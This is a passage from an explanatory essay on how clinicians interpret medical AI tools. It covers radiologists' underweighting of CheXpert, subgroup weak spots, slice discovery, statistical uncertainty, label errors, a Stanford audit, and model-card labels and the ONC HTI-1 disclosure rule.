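Agarwal and colleagues measured how professionals combine the two sources. They recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and gave them chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The AI, an academic program called CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and estimates the probability of each of several findings. The radiologists saw some cases with only the X-ray and others with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both added. For each finding, they gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

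To see how the AI changed a radiologist's mind, the researchers needed two readings of the same patient by the same radiologist. A group of 33 radiologists read every case under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier one. Another 35 read each case first without the AI and then with it.

Most of the findings had no definitive test, so the researchers measured the accuracy of the answers by their agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity (areas where something other than air seems to fill the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the central chest.

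The AI's AUC was 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistically ideal combination of the radiologists' readings and the AI's output would have reached 0.88, but seeing the output did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy. They did pay attention to it, since the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

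On average, the AI made little difference to radiologists' performance, but its effect varied by case. It helped when it predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent and hurt when its prediction was uncertain. Radiologists also did worse with the AI when they had been confident without it that a finding was absent. Overall, 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern with a model of how people update:

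$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \times \log(\text{AI's likelihood ratio}) + d \times \log(\text{own odds})$$

A perfect reasoner would have *b* and *d* equal to 1 and would use the likelihood ratio for patients who look this way to her. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, with *b* estimated at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. The radiologists also behaved as if the AI's prediction were independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray. The version of the model that included this mistake fitted the data much better than the versions without it.

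The invented tool illustrates the size of the first error. For the two patients who started at 20% and whom the tool cleared, a clinician who weighed the output as these radiologists weighed CheXpert's would end up at about 14% in group A and 19% in group B, when the calculation gives 2% and 9%. She would order a test for both patients, so the profile would have made no difference to her decisions.

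Underweighting is fairly harmless. Someone who makes only that mistake moves in the right direction but stops too soon, so any decision they change because of the AI changes for the better. Ignoring the overlap is more dangerous because it can move them in the wrong direction. In 22.5% of the assessments, the AI's output taken alone pointed in the opposite direction from the change it should have prompted, given the radiologist's first opinion. Showing the output in those cases raised the average error by 0.042, on a probability scale where the usual error was about 0.22. In another 25.1%, the output pointed the right way and was, if anything, too weak, and showing it cut the error by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, it pointed the right way too strongly, and the error rose by 0.032. Weighted by how common they were, these effects nearly cancel out.

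The likelihood ratio calculated from a profile's sensitivity and specificity ignores the clinician's own reading, so a clinician who follows the textbook method makes the radiologists' second mistake. Teaching her to give the tool its full weight could make her estimates less accurate. In the example of the shared misses, full weight lowers her estimate from 14% to 5.7%, when the right answer is 16.7%. With a quarter of the weight, her estimate would fall only to about 11%, which is still wrong but closer.

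It is hard to say whether a profile would have helped these radiologists. Before they started, they had seen figures for the AI's performance on various findings and fifty example cases with its output, and they knew that it used only the X-ray. They still did not combine the two sources well. As far as the paper reports, the figures did not compare groups of patients. Agarwal and colleagues also leave open whether the radiologists misunderstood how the AI performed or understood it correctly but reasoned badly. A profile could correct a misunderstanding, but it would do little for poor reasoning. The paper also mentions later research in which radiologists who had a better idea of their own accuracy gained more from the AI. This fits the suspicion that the dermatologists in the web experiment misjudged their own accuracy more than the tool's.

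The researchers recommend that radiologists and the AI stop working together in most cases. They calculated which cases of possible airspace opacity should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with the AI. If a miss is serious enough, a radiologist should take part in 51% of cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction. If the radiologists had combined the AI's prediction with their own judgment perfectly, far more cases would have gone to a radiologist with the AI.

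The results call for caution because an earlier version, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), appeared in a working-paper series without peer review, and the researchers had not registered the updating model in advance. CheXpert also dates from 2019, and the case for keeping radiologists and AI apart might change with a tool that made fewer mistakes or used the clinical history. But the updating model isn't needed to show that experts moved towards a better-than-average AI and gained nothing on average.

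### When the tool changes the starting estimate

The update also assumes that the AI has not influenced the clinician's 20% estimate. An experiment by von Felten and colleagues suggests that it may soon do so. They asked 46 lay people in Britain to diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever from ten nonspecific symptoms, first alone and then with advice from an AI. The instructions described dengue as very rare in Europe. Each participant saw 60 patients with each of two AIs. One AI was trained on equal numbers of the three diseases. The other was trained on data in which about nine in ten patients had dengue, a fault known as class imbalance, and it diagnosed dengue too often. The researchers picked the cases so that each AI was right exactly half the time.

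Advice from the balanced AI lowered participants' odds of choosing dengue over a cold by about a fifth, while advice from the imbalanced AI raised them by more than half. The answers participants gave before seeing the advice also changed as they worked through the cases. They chose dengue more and more often with the imbalanced AI and less often with the balanced one.

This happened even though participants mostly rejected the imbalanced AI's advice. They followed it in only 12% of the cases where it was right and they had been wrong, compared with 55% for the balanced AI. When the imbalanced AI contradicted their correct first answers, they kept 75% of them, compared with 58% for the balanced AI. Apparently people can distrust a tool's individual outputs and still pick up the impression those outputs give of what is common.

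It is less clear from the study whether they were wrong to do so. The fictitious patients came from a dataset with equal numbers of the three diseases, so dengue was far more common in the experiment than the instructions indicated. A participant who rejected a correct diagnosis of dengue because dengue is rare was reasoning sensibly, but this counted as a failure to rely on the AI. A participant who gradually came to expect more dengue was arguably learning something true about the patients in the experiment. The sample was also small, and nobody has shown that experienced clinicians would drift in the same way.

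The risk is still worth guarding against, because even a decent tool's rate of positive outputs is a poor guide to prevalence. The invented tool flags 16% of group A, where 10% are ill. A clinician who came to think that 16% had the disease would start with too high an estimate for each patient, and a positive output would then raise it further. Writing down an estimate before looking at the output helps with the current patient, but it would not stop her estimates from drifting over hundreds of earlier patients.

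### A patient who belongs to several groups

Profiles usually list subgroups one at a time, but every patient belongs to several. Suppose the invented tool's profile also covers age, and 20 (1%) of the 2,000 patients under 50 whom the tool cleared were ill. If a 40-year-old man with an implant gets a negative output, his chance of being ill is 1% based on his age but 14% based on his implant. If 100 of the cleared patients were both under 50 and had an implant, the published figures would allow for anywhere from 0 to 20 of them being ill. The risk for patients like him could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 20%, which is a range that includes the 3.3% threshold for a test.

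Philosophers call the problem of choosing which group's figure to apply to a person the reference-class problem. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, raises it against the common claim that a risk score calibrated within groups means the same thing for everyone. In her invented example, an algorithm gives Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, a risk score of 8 out of 10. Among people with that score, the predicted outcome occurs in 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds, 67.5% of women and 70% of white women aged 20. The algorithm is perfectly calibrated by race and by age, but that doesn't determine which figure applies to Emily.

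Hu considers it a partial heuristic at best to use the narrowest group available, which for the 40-year-old is the 100 patients who share both his features. The patient could also be grouped by body weight, type of scanner and reason for the scan, and each added feature shrinks the group until nobody is left. Well before that, the figures become too uncertain to use. Leaving out irrelevant features would help, but it is often unclear which ones those are. Hu cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who doubts that any theory will identify the right group, including the proposal to take the narrowest one with reliable statistics. A profile also can't list every group that matters. Hu points out that for any imperfect algorithm there is a group in which it is always wrong, namely the people it is wrong about.

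The radiologist's own first opinion puts patients into one more group, those she would have cleared herself. If a patient with implants looks well to her, the tool's error rate among all patients with implants is the wrong figure, because it includes patients who don't look well to her. Shared misses, the cases that both she and the tool miss, are therefore an instance of the same problem.

Computer scientists have tried to solve this problem in the algorithm itself. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, describe multicalibration, a technique for producing probabilities that fit the data in many overlapping groups at once. A tool built this way could give the 40-year-old a single probability consistent with what is known about implants, age and the two together. Hu accepts that this can make predictions more accurate but denies that it solves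 the problem, since an imperfect algorithm will still be miscalibrated for some group. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) adds that only unlimited data would single out one multicalibrated model. With the data hospitals have, several equally accurate models can give the same patient different probabilities.

A clinician can often make a decision without knowing the right probability. If every plausible figure falls on the same side of the threshold, the conflict between them doesn't matter. It does matter for the 40-year-old, but the two possible mistakes are not equally harmful. Sending him home does about three units more harm than testing him if his risk is 14%, while testing him does 0.7 units more harm than sending him home if his risk is 1%. This favours the test unless the 1% figure for his age is much more likely to be the relevant one, and there is little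 reason to think it is, because metal can obscure part of a scan in a patient of any age.

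## How weak spots are found and how certain the figures are

The invented tool's weakness was easy to find because the hospital knew which patients had an implant and somebody thought to count them separately. Researchers who test real tools often lack that information, and the feature behind the errors may be one nobody recorded. They can name groups in advance and test each one, or let a program search the data for groups in which errors cluster. Both methods produce estimates from a limited number of patients, and some of the recorded diagnoses may be wrong.

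### Testing groups named in advance

The simpler method starts with a list of patient groups. Researchers collect cases for which they know the diagnosis and which groups each patient belongs to, run the tool at the threshold clinicians will use, and calculate its sensitivity, specificity and other measures for each group. They then compare each group with all the other patients and test whether chance could explain the difference.

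According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, submissions to the American regulator break results down by features such as age, sex and race, scanner and scanning protocol, and the type or size of the disease. Fairness studies in healthcare AI use a narrower range of groups, most of them demographic. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 such studies and found that 90% defined groups by demographic features, 14% by clinical ones and 5% by the scanner or the hospital. The review's search required the phrase "bias mitigation", which probably favoured demographic studies, but the imbalance is still large. A clinician who wants to know how well a tool works on patients with implants will find little in this literature.

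A performance gap between two groups doesn't reveal its cause, because the groups usually differ in several ways at once. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* tested a mammography model and found that architectural distortion, a disturbance of the breast tissue, made misses more likely even after accounting for breast density, race and age. In the same analysis, density affected false alarms but not misses.

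Differences between patients can also make a tool look better than it is. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* describes a model that predicts which patients will keep taking opioids after surgery. The model appeared to work much better for Black patients, who made up less than 5% of the sample, than for White patients, but the gap shrank when the researchers compared Black and White patients with similar characteristics. A hospital whose patients resemble the original sample might still see the full gap, but one with a different mix might not.

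### Hidden stratification

The best-known case of a hidden weak spot involves a program that looked for pneumothorax, a collapse of the lung caused by air leaking into the space around it. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined the program in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Its overall AUC was 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. When the team sorted the cases by whether a drain was visible, the AUC was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without.

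Four in five cases had a drain, so they largely determined the program's average performance. But patients with a drain have already been diagnosed and treated. The program did worst on the untreated patients, who had the most to gain from it.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called this problem hidden stratification, meaning that the data contain unrecognised groups on which a tool may perform differently. They found a milder example in another program, which detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones.

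Other pneumothorax tools may not share the weakness to the same degree. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, tested a classifier built on MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical text. Its AUC was 0.840 with a drain and 0.812 without. One tool's profile is therefore a poor substitute for another's, even when both tools look for the same disease in the same collection of images.

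### Searching the data for clusters of errors

Reading through errors by hand is slow, and it depends on somebody noticing the pattern. Slice discovery automates part of the work ("slice" is another word for subgroup). With images, a search that uses a program such as DOMINO goes roughly like this:

1. Run the tool on images with known diagnoses and record its outputs.
2. Use a second, general-purpose model to turn each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar numbers.
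3. Cluster the images that are alike in appearance, in the tool's output and in the true diagnosis.
4. Calculate the tool's performance in each cluster.
5. Have a person look at the worst clusters and describe what the images share.
6. Test the description on other images that fit it.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, studied the fifth step with 15 computer science students and everyday photographs. The students looked at clusters in which a program had often failed to spot an object, such as a train, and described the kind of picture that seemed to cause the failures. The researchers then gathered more pictures that fitted each description and counted the description as correct if the program's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its usual level.

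By that standard, 73% of the descriptions were correct for DOMINO's clusters, 49% for those of a second program, PlaneSpot, and 35% for random collections of errors. Descriptions that fitted more of the pictures in a cluster were no more likely to be correct. For example, a cluster might contain a dozen failures that all show trains in snow, even though the program recognises most trains in snow. The three students who saw the same cluster all gave the same description only a quarter of the time. Radiologists know far more about X-rays than these students did, but a cluster of errors could mislead them in the same way, so the sixth step matters.

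Health records make weak spots easier to describe, because a program can search for combinations of features that the hospital has already recorded. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, built such a program, AFISP. They tested it on their own model for predicting which hospital patients would deteriorate, using 60,998 admissions to five Johns Hopkins hospitals and 91 features, mostly other illnesses. AFISP first found the 10% of admissions on which the model was expected to perform worst. It then searched for short rules, each using up to three features, that picked out those patients.

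The search found 13 groups. The worst was 562 patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease, with an AUC of 0.81 compared with 0.986 overall. Nine of the 13 groups were defined by a combination of features, so testing one feature at a time would not have identified them. A doctor can check a patient's record for anaemia and lung disease, so this kind of result is much easier to use than a cluster of similar-looking images.

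### A search through 223,228 chest X-rays

According to *GH-ESD* (2025), the usual benchmarks for slice discovery rely on simplified problems. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tried slice discovery on real medical images. They trained a program to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, using 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually detailed patient information. On the 22,281 images they kept for the final test, the program was 87% accurate but found only 47% of the enlarged hearts.

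The researchers then ran a simplified version of DOMINO that ignores the true diagnosis, and set it to form 15 groups. It learned the groups from a separate set of 22,263 images, then sorted the final test images into them. For comparison, they tested 17 groups defined by recorded features such as age, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam.

| | 17 named groups | 15 discovered groups |
|---|---|---|
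| Range of accuracy | 80% to 94% | 61% to 92% |
| Range of sensitivity | 39% to 60% | 10% to 98% |
| Range of AUC | 0.82 to 0.88 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| Groups whose accuracy differed significantly | 8 | 11 |
| Groups whose sensitivity differed significantly | 6 | 7 |

Ten of the discovered groups also differed significantly in specificity, but only one differed in AUC. A strength of the study is that these results held up on images that were not used to form the groups. But those images came from the same collection, so nobody yet knows whether the groups would be weak spots at another hospital.

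A more basic problem with the gaps in sensitivity and specificity is that the search sorted images partly by the program's own output. If researchers group together all the patients a tool has flagged, sensitivity in that group will be 100% and specificity 0%, however good the tool is. Group A5 came close to this, with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 2%. Its accuracy of 61% was almost exactly the share of its patients who had an enlarged heart. In effect, Bissoto and colleagues had measured the predictive value of a positive output for those images. A5 was also the only group with a significant difference in AUC, which tends to fall when the scores in a group are similar.

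The descriptions of the groups are less certain than the groups themselves. The program found only about 10% of the enlarged hearts in group A0, which contained a disproportionate number of men with a high body mass index (BMI). Bissoto and colleagues suggest that clinicians could assess patients with these characteristics manually. But the program found 47% of the enlarged hearts among patients with a BMI over 40 and 48% among men, which is no worse than average. It might still do badly on men with a high BMI, but the published results include no figure for them.

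The same thing happened when the researchers replaced the general-purpose image model with one trained on biomedical data. The new search produced different groups, including one described as "older patients" with a sensitivity of 17%, but sensitivity for all patients over 60 was 45%. A clinician who applied these descriptions to every patient who fit them would distrust the program for thousands of patients on whom it did no worse than usual.

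Some groups had no adequate description. The researchers described both A4 and A14 as patients with support devices, such as tubes, plus something unknown, yet sensitivity was 39% in one group and 15% in the other. A radiologist could not tell which group a new patient belonged to. A computer could assign the patient to a group and show a warning, but the radiologist would have to accept the warning without knowing the reason for it.

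Slice discovery can find strong patterns. When the researchers added two artificial marks to the X-rays and trained a program on them, the search separated the images according to which marks they carried. It also helped them notice that pacemakers were common in one of the worst groups. Retraining the program to do better on that group raised its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on images labelled for pacemakers from 70.0% to 73.2%. For now, the method looks more useful to developers, who can investigate a suspicious cluster, than to clinicians.

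### How many patients a figure needs

Suppose the hospital had tested the invented tool on 1,000 scans rather than 10,000. Group B, the patients with implants, would have included about 30 people with the disease, and the tool would have found about 21 of them. The sensitivity would still be 70%, but it would be much less certain. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated studies. Bissoto and colleagues used Wilson's formula:

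$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For sensitivity, *p̂* is the share of ill patients the tool found, *n* is the number of ill patients, and *z* is 1.96.

| Ill patients found | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 21 of 30 | 70% | 52% to 83% |
| 210 of 300 | 70% | 65% to 75% |
| 2,100 of 3,000 | 70% | 68% to 72% |

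Ten times as many patients make the confidence interval only about three times narrower. Sensitivity is calculated only from patients who have the disease, and few people in screening do. About 8 in 1,000 women in the Johns Hopkins mammography study had cancer. At that rate, a subgroup would need about 37,500 women to include 300 cancers. Pedersen and colleagues had four pneumothorax cases from one make of X-ray machine in their second set of images, so the AUC for that machine is nearly meaningless.

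Even a study with 30 ill patients can be precise enough for a decision. The clinician put the risk for the patient with an implant at 20% before the tool cleared him. If the tool's sensitivity is anywhere from 52% to 83%, his risk is now between 5% and 13%, still above the 3.3% threshold for a further test.

### False findings when researchers test many groups

Researchers commonly call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If they test 20 groups and the tool works equally well in all of them, they have about a 64% chance of at least one false finding, assuming the tests are independent. Automated searches test far more than 20 groups. The 91 features in the Johns Hopkins data, used one or two at a time, define 34,716 possible groups. At the 5% level, chance alone could produce more than 1,700 false weak spots.

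The usual remedy is to set a stricter threshold for each test. The Bonferroni correction, which Bissoto and colleagues used, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 groups, each test would have to meet a threshold of 0.25%. Subbaswamy and colleagues used the Holm–Bonferroni method, which applies that threshold to the strongest result and relaxes it slightly for each one after that. Both corrections make it easier to miss a real weakness in a small group.

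A long list of weak groups is hard to use, but a shorter one may leave out the group that matters. An exhaustive search program called Slice Finder found 748 weak groups in the Johns Hopkins data, more than any doctor could keep in mind. They included all 13 that AFISP found, and many were largely the same patients under different descriptions. In 50 simulations with a planted weak spot, Slice Finder found it 95% of the time and AFISP 83%.

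Searching for weak spots tends to exaggerate even the real ones, because the groups that score worst are partly those that did badly by chance. Retesting the groups on new data corrects for this. Subbaswamy and colleagues used the same admissions to find their groups and to test them, so their milder results, such as an AUC of 0.93 for patients transferred from nursing facilities, need confirmation, but the gap for patients with anaemia and lung disease is too large to dismiss as chance.

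### Labels that are wrong more often in some groups

A tool's measured accuracy depends partly on whether the diagnoses it is marked against are correct. In many public X-ray collections, software extracts these diagnoses from radiologists' reports. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), Oakden-Rayner checked one such collection by eye. About 90% of the images labelled as pneumothorax showed it, but only 60% of the labelled images without a chest drain did.

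Errors like these can create a weak spot where none exists. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity and specificity of 92% in two groups. In the first, 90% of the positive labels are right, and in the second, 60% are. The tool correctly clears most of the mislabelled patients, but the test counts each of them as a miss:

$$\text{First group: } 0.90 \times 0.92 + 0.10 \times 0.08 = 84\%$$

$$\text{Second group: } 0.60 \times 0.92 + 0.40 \times 0.08 = 58\%$$

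The apparent gap of 26 percentage points comes entirely from the labels. Some of the gap between pneumothorax patients with and without drains could have the same cause. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report 0.90 and 0.60 as the program's positive predictive values with and without drains, but the dataset paper gives the same two numbers for the accuracy of the labels. Researchers can avoid this problem by using images that a specialist has checked. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeats its main test on a collection in which a radiologist had outlined every pneumothorax.

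The labels that define the groups can be wrong too. Pedersen and colleagues took their drain labels for patients without pneumothorax from another program, and three of the five images they checked had a drain that the program had missed. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but the result is a reason for caution about automated labels. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) used a stricter method, keeping only the images whose drain labels its classifier assigned with high confidence. That probably reduced the errors, but it also removed the images in which a drain was hard to see.

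### An audit at Stanford

In 2021 and 2022, a team at Stanford Health Care audited two models that estimate a patient's risk of dying within a year. Doctors wanted to use them to decide which patients to talk to about their wishes for future care. One was the End-of-Life Index from Epic, the company behind the sepsis model, and the other was Stanford's own.

Waiting to see who died would have delayed the audit, so the team asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within a year, or within two years in primary care. A "no" counted as a positive case. The last column of the table compares the number of positive cases with the number the model predicted, and a well-calibrated model would score 1.

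| Setting | Model | Patients | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | Epic | 338 | 37% | 83% | 4.1 |
| Cancer wards | Epic | 150 | 27% | 88% | 3.0 |
| Cancer wards | Stanford | 114 | 89% | 82% | 1.7 |
| General wards | Epic | 305 | 20% | 76% | 2.5 |
| General wards | Stanford | 225 | 69% | 80% | 1.5 |

Clinicians agreed with most of the flags from either model, but on the wards Epic's model missed most of the patients they were worried about. These figures measure agreement with doctors, not how well the models predict death. Doctors on the wards could also see the Stanford model's flag when they answered, which may have made that model look better than it was.

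Among Hispanic or Latino patients on the cancer wards whose race was recorded as "Other", Epic's model flagged 2 of the 22 whom doctors considered at risk, and none of the 13 men among them. The team called this lower sensitivity statistically significant, but the 95% Wilson interval for 2 out of 22 runs from 3% to 28%, which includes the model's overall sensitivity of 27%. The result was also one of many comparisons.

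The team calculated its intervals by bootstrapping, drawing new samples at random from the same patients and recalculating the figure each time. This method fails for the 13 men because all of them were misses, so every new sample is also all misses and the interval has no width. Wilson's formula gives a range from 0% to 23%. The team also could not tell whether the model had underestimated these patients' risk or the doctors had overestimated it. The result is a good reason to collect more data, but it is too uncertain to list in a profile as an established weakness.

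Ten people who would help decide whether to use the models filled in a survey after seeing the results. All ten said that subgroup performance would affect their decision, and nine said the same of subgroup calibration. This is weak evidence about clinicians in general, because the respondents had co-written the audit. The questions were also about adopting a model, which is a different decision from whether to trust one output. Eight of the ten named poor demographic data as a barrier to making such audits routine.

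The audit took an average of 115 person-hours across the three settings, and eight to ten months from start to finish. Data processing took 48 of those hours. The clinicians spent only about nine hours answering, but the team spent 24 hours asking for their answers and another 24 on an incentive scheme that involved chocolate. The team thought a repeat would take about 75 hours. That is manageable for a large academic hospital with one or two models, but much less so for a small one with dozens.

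### Why figures expire

A profile describes how one version of a tool performed on one set of patients at one time. *Chest radiographs and machine learning* says a tool may do well in one place and badly in another partly because equipment, patients and the mix of diseases differ, and it calls for testing in local populations. The first Epic sepsis model did worse where patients had more sepsis, cancer and other illnesses, according to research that Subbaswamy and colleagues cite. A hospital with many cancer patients could have treated that finding as a warning before it had its own results.

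Performance can also drift at a single hospital as patients, treatments and record-keeping change. Some kinds of drift affect a tool's average accuracy more than its profile. If the share of the invented tool's patients with implants rose from 10% to 20%, its overall accuracy would fall from 90.5% to 89%, but the figures for each group would still be correct. A new type of implant or a new scanner could change the group figures too.

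After a software update, the profile describes a version of the tool that is no longer in use. Outside tests of the first Epic sepsis model are a poor guide to the second, which did better at the four health systems that tested it. A hospital that has kept a set of scans with confirmed diagnoses can run the new version on them before switching. Because the patients are the same, any change in the results must come from the software. The hospital also needs recent cases, because old scans cannot reveal drift.

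Local practice varies, and monitoring by subgroup is still largely a proposal. The health systems in the sepsis study tuned the model locally, and Stanford's review process for new AI tools includes a monitoring plan. Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest repeating the search for weak groups as new data arrive, as do Bissoto and colleagues, but neither team has tried this in a working hospital.

The easiest figures for a hospital to monitor are those that don't require a diagnosis, such as how often a tool raises a flag or how many patients belong to a group for which it is known to be less accurate. The hospital can investigate if these figures change. Measuring sensitivity is harder because the hospital has to find out which of the patients the tool cleared were ill, and many of them will never have another test.

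Even with perfect follow-up, cases accumulate slowly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 70% to 60% in group B, the hospital would need about 360 ill patients with implants from before the change and another 360 from after it. At 10,000 scans a year, collecting the second set would take about 14 months.

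## The labels and legal rules that put performance figures before clinicians

Clinicians can use an up-to-date figure only if they see it. Researchers have designed short documents to carry such figures, and lawmakers in the United States and Europe have made some of the contents compulsory. The American requirement for health-record software began to apply in January 2025 and ends on 28 December 2026.

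### Model cards and the Model Facts label

The model card comes from general machine learning. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as a short document that developers publish with a trained model. It describes what the model is for, what data went into it and how the developers tested it. Mitchell and colleagues also wanted developers to report results separately for each relevant group and for combinations of groups, such as older women. Combinations matter for the 40-year-old man with an implant because a clinician could not determine his risk from separate figures for age and implants.

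Model cards have a wide audience that includes software developers and policymakers, but a nurse answering a sepsis alert needs something shorter. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a one-page "Model Facts" label for clinicians, laid out like the product information for food, drugs and devices. Guidelines such as STARD-AI improve what researchers publish, but clinicians often use a model without reading that research. Sendak and colleagues therefore want the information to accompany the model.

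They trace the idea to a discussion of a model that estimates newly admitted patients' risk of dying in hospital. The team behind it wanted to prompt earlier conversations about palliative care and the goals of treatment. The model had done well on past records, at other hospitals and in live use. Then someone asked whether it could also help decide who should go to intensive care.

The team couldn't answer that question from the model's good results. They remembered a model that Microsoft researchers had described in 2015, which predicted deaths among patients with pneumonia and rated those with asthma as lower risk. Patients with asthma had died less often because doctors had sent them to intensive care and treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who needed less care could have withdrawn the treatment that kept these patients alive. A label therefore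 has to state what the model is for as well as how accurate it is.

### The sepsis label, field by field

The example label is for a model that predicts sepsis. Some of its sections could affect what a clinician does next much more than others.

| Section | What it covers | Effect on a bedside decision |
|---|---|---|
| Name, locale and version | Which model this is and where it runs | Little, if the hospital keeps the label current |
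| Summary | What the model does | Little after the first reading |
| Mechanism | How the model calculates the risk score | Some, if it lists the inputs |
| Validation and performance | Test results, including AUC and positive predictive value | Some from predictive value, almost none from AUC |
| Uses and directions | Which patients the model is for and how to use it | Large when a patient falls outside the intended group |
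| Warnings | Where and when not to use the model | Large |
| Other information | Links to publications | Almost none |

The locale on the label matters more to the hospital than to the clinician. Sendak and colleagues want a new label whenever a model moves to a new setting. This is needed because the same score can mean different things at different hospitals, as it did with the second Epic Sepsis Model. Someone at each hospital has to check that it has the right label, but a doctor has no reason to do so for every patient.

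The mechanism section is useful mainly because it lists the model's inputs. The type of model, such as a neural network, makes no difference to the patient. But if the score already uses the blood results the doctor has just read, she should avoid counting them twice.

Sendak and colleagues write that AUC gives "no actionable guidance" to a clinician who receives an alert, yet their example label includes it. Positive predictive value is easier to use, but it may not change much about what the clinician does. Suppose a label lists a sensitivity of 60% and a positive predictive value of 20% at a hospital where 60 in every 1,000 patients develop sepsis. For every 1,000 patients, the model would flag 180, of whom 36 would have sepsis, and miss another 24 who have it. A one-in-five chance of sepsis would justify examining the patient, but so would a one-in-ten chance, so the exact figure would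 rarely affect that decision.

The label could be more useful when the model has not raised an alert. About 3% of unflagged patients (24 of 820) have sepsis. But suppose a doctor has examined a patient and put the chance of sepsis at 20%. If the model's errors are unrelated to what she noticed, the absence of an alert lowers her estimate only to about 11%, so she should keep investigating. The positive predictive value alone is not enough to calculate this. She needs the sensitivity and specificity, and she can derive the specificity from the three figures in the example.

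Clinicians can apply the warnings without calculating anything. According to the warnings, they should use the model only in settings where it has been evaluated, and should stop using it for a patient after the first episode of sepsis. They should not use it in intensive care without further evaluation, and nobody should let it assign treatment automatically. An intensive care nurse who reads this knows to disregard the score. She can't tell from the warnings whether the model performs badly in intensive care or hasn't been tested there, but the distinction makes little difference to her next decision.

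The label has no main section for results by patient group, although Sendak and colleagues say that users may need to know the demographic make-up of the training and test data. A hospital could fill in every section for the invented scan tool with aggregate figures and never mention implants. The make-up of the test data might show how many patients had an implant, but not that the tool missed more disease in them. The radiologist would learn this only if somebody added it to the warnings.

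Sendak and colleagues describe the label as a starting point for discussion and say it needs rigorous testing before anyone adopts it. They cite "Drug Facts" boxes as a template, and those had already been tested in several randomised trials. They also leave open where the label should appear. A link in the health record may work for a risk score on a screen, but some models send a text message, and the recipient may not realise that a model was involved.

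The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies, has since produced a longer template called the Applied Model Card. Like the Model Facts label, it has sections for directions and warnings, but it also covers known biases, funding and maintenance. It groups the results under usefulness, fairness and safety. The fairness heading gives developers an obvious place for subgroup results, something the Model Facts label lacks. Developers still choose which groups to compare, so they could fill in the section without testing the group that matters most. The extra detail is more useful to a committee deciding whether to buy a tool than to a doctor with a patient waiting.

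### Model cards in American health records

The US health department's Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification programme for health-record software. Providers need certified products to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. More than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to National Law Review, so a condition of certification affects almost every hospital.

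ONC used this leverage in its HTI-1 rule, finalised in December 2023. The rule covered "predictive decision support interventions", such as sepsis alerts and readmission risk scores. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post about the rule's repeal, developers had to make 31 facts available about each tool. These "source attributes" included who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data and its performance. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association, also lists out-of-scope uses and whether the tool uses particular demographic data.

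The disclosure duty applied to any predictive tool that a developer supplied as part of a certified product. ONC made clear that this included tools made by other companies, so a health-record vendor that bought its sepsis model elsewhere still had to comply.

The attributes included measures of the tool's validity and fairness in its test data. They also included measures from outside hospitals or local patients, but a developer without these could mark them as unavailable. The regulation let the developer choose the groups and measures. It therefore required some of the material for a performance profile but did not guarantee that a clinician would find the weakness relevant to her patient.

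The rule didn't guarantee that a clinician would see the information. The HIMSS fact sheet says that developers had to give end users a plain-language description "via direct display, drill down, or link out", so a link somewhere in the record was enough. ONC (2024) also explained that a developer could restrict access to selected users if its client, such as a hospital, preferred that. A developer could therefore comply fully even if most of a hospital's doctors had no access to the information.

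### Why ONC removed the requirement

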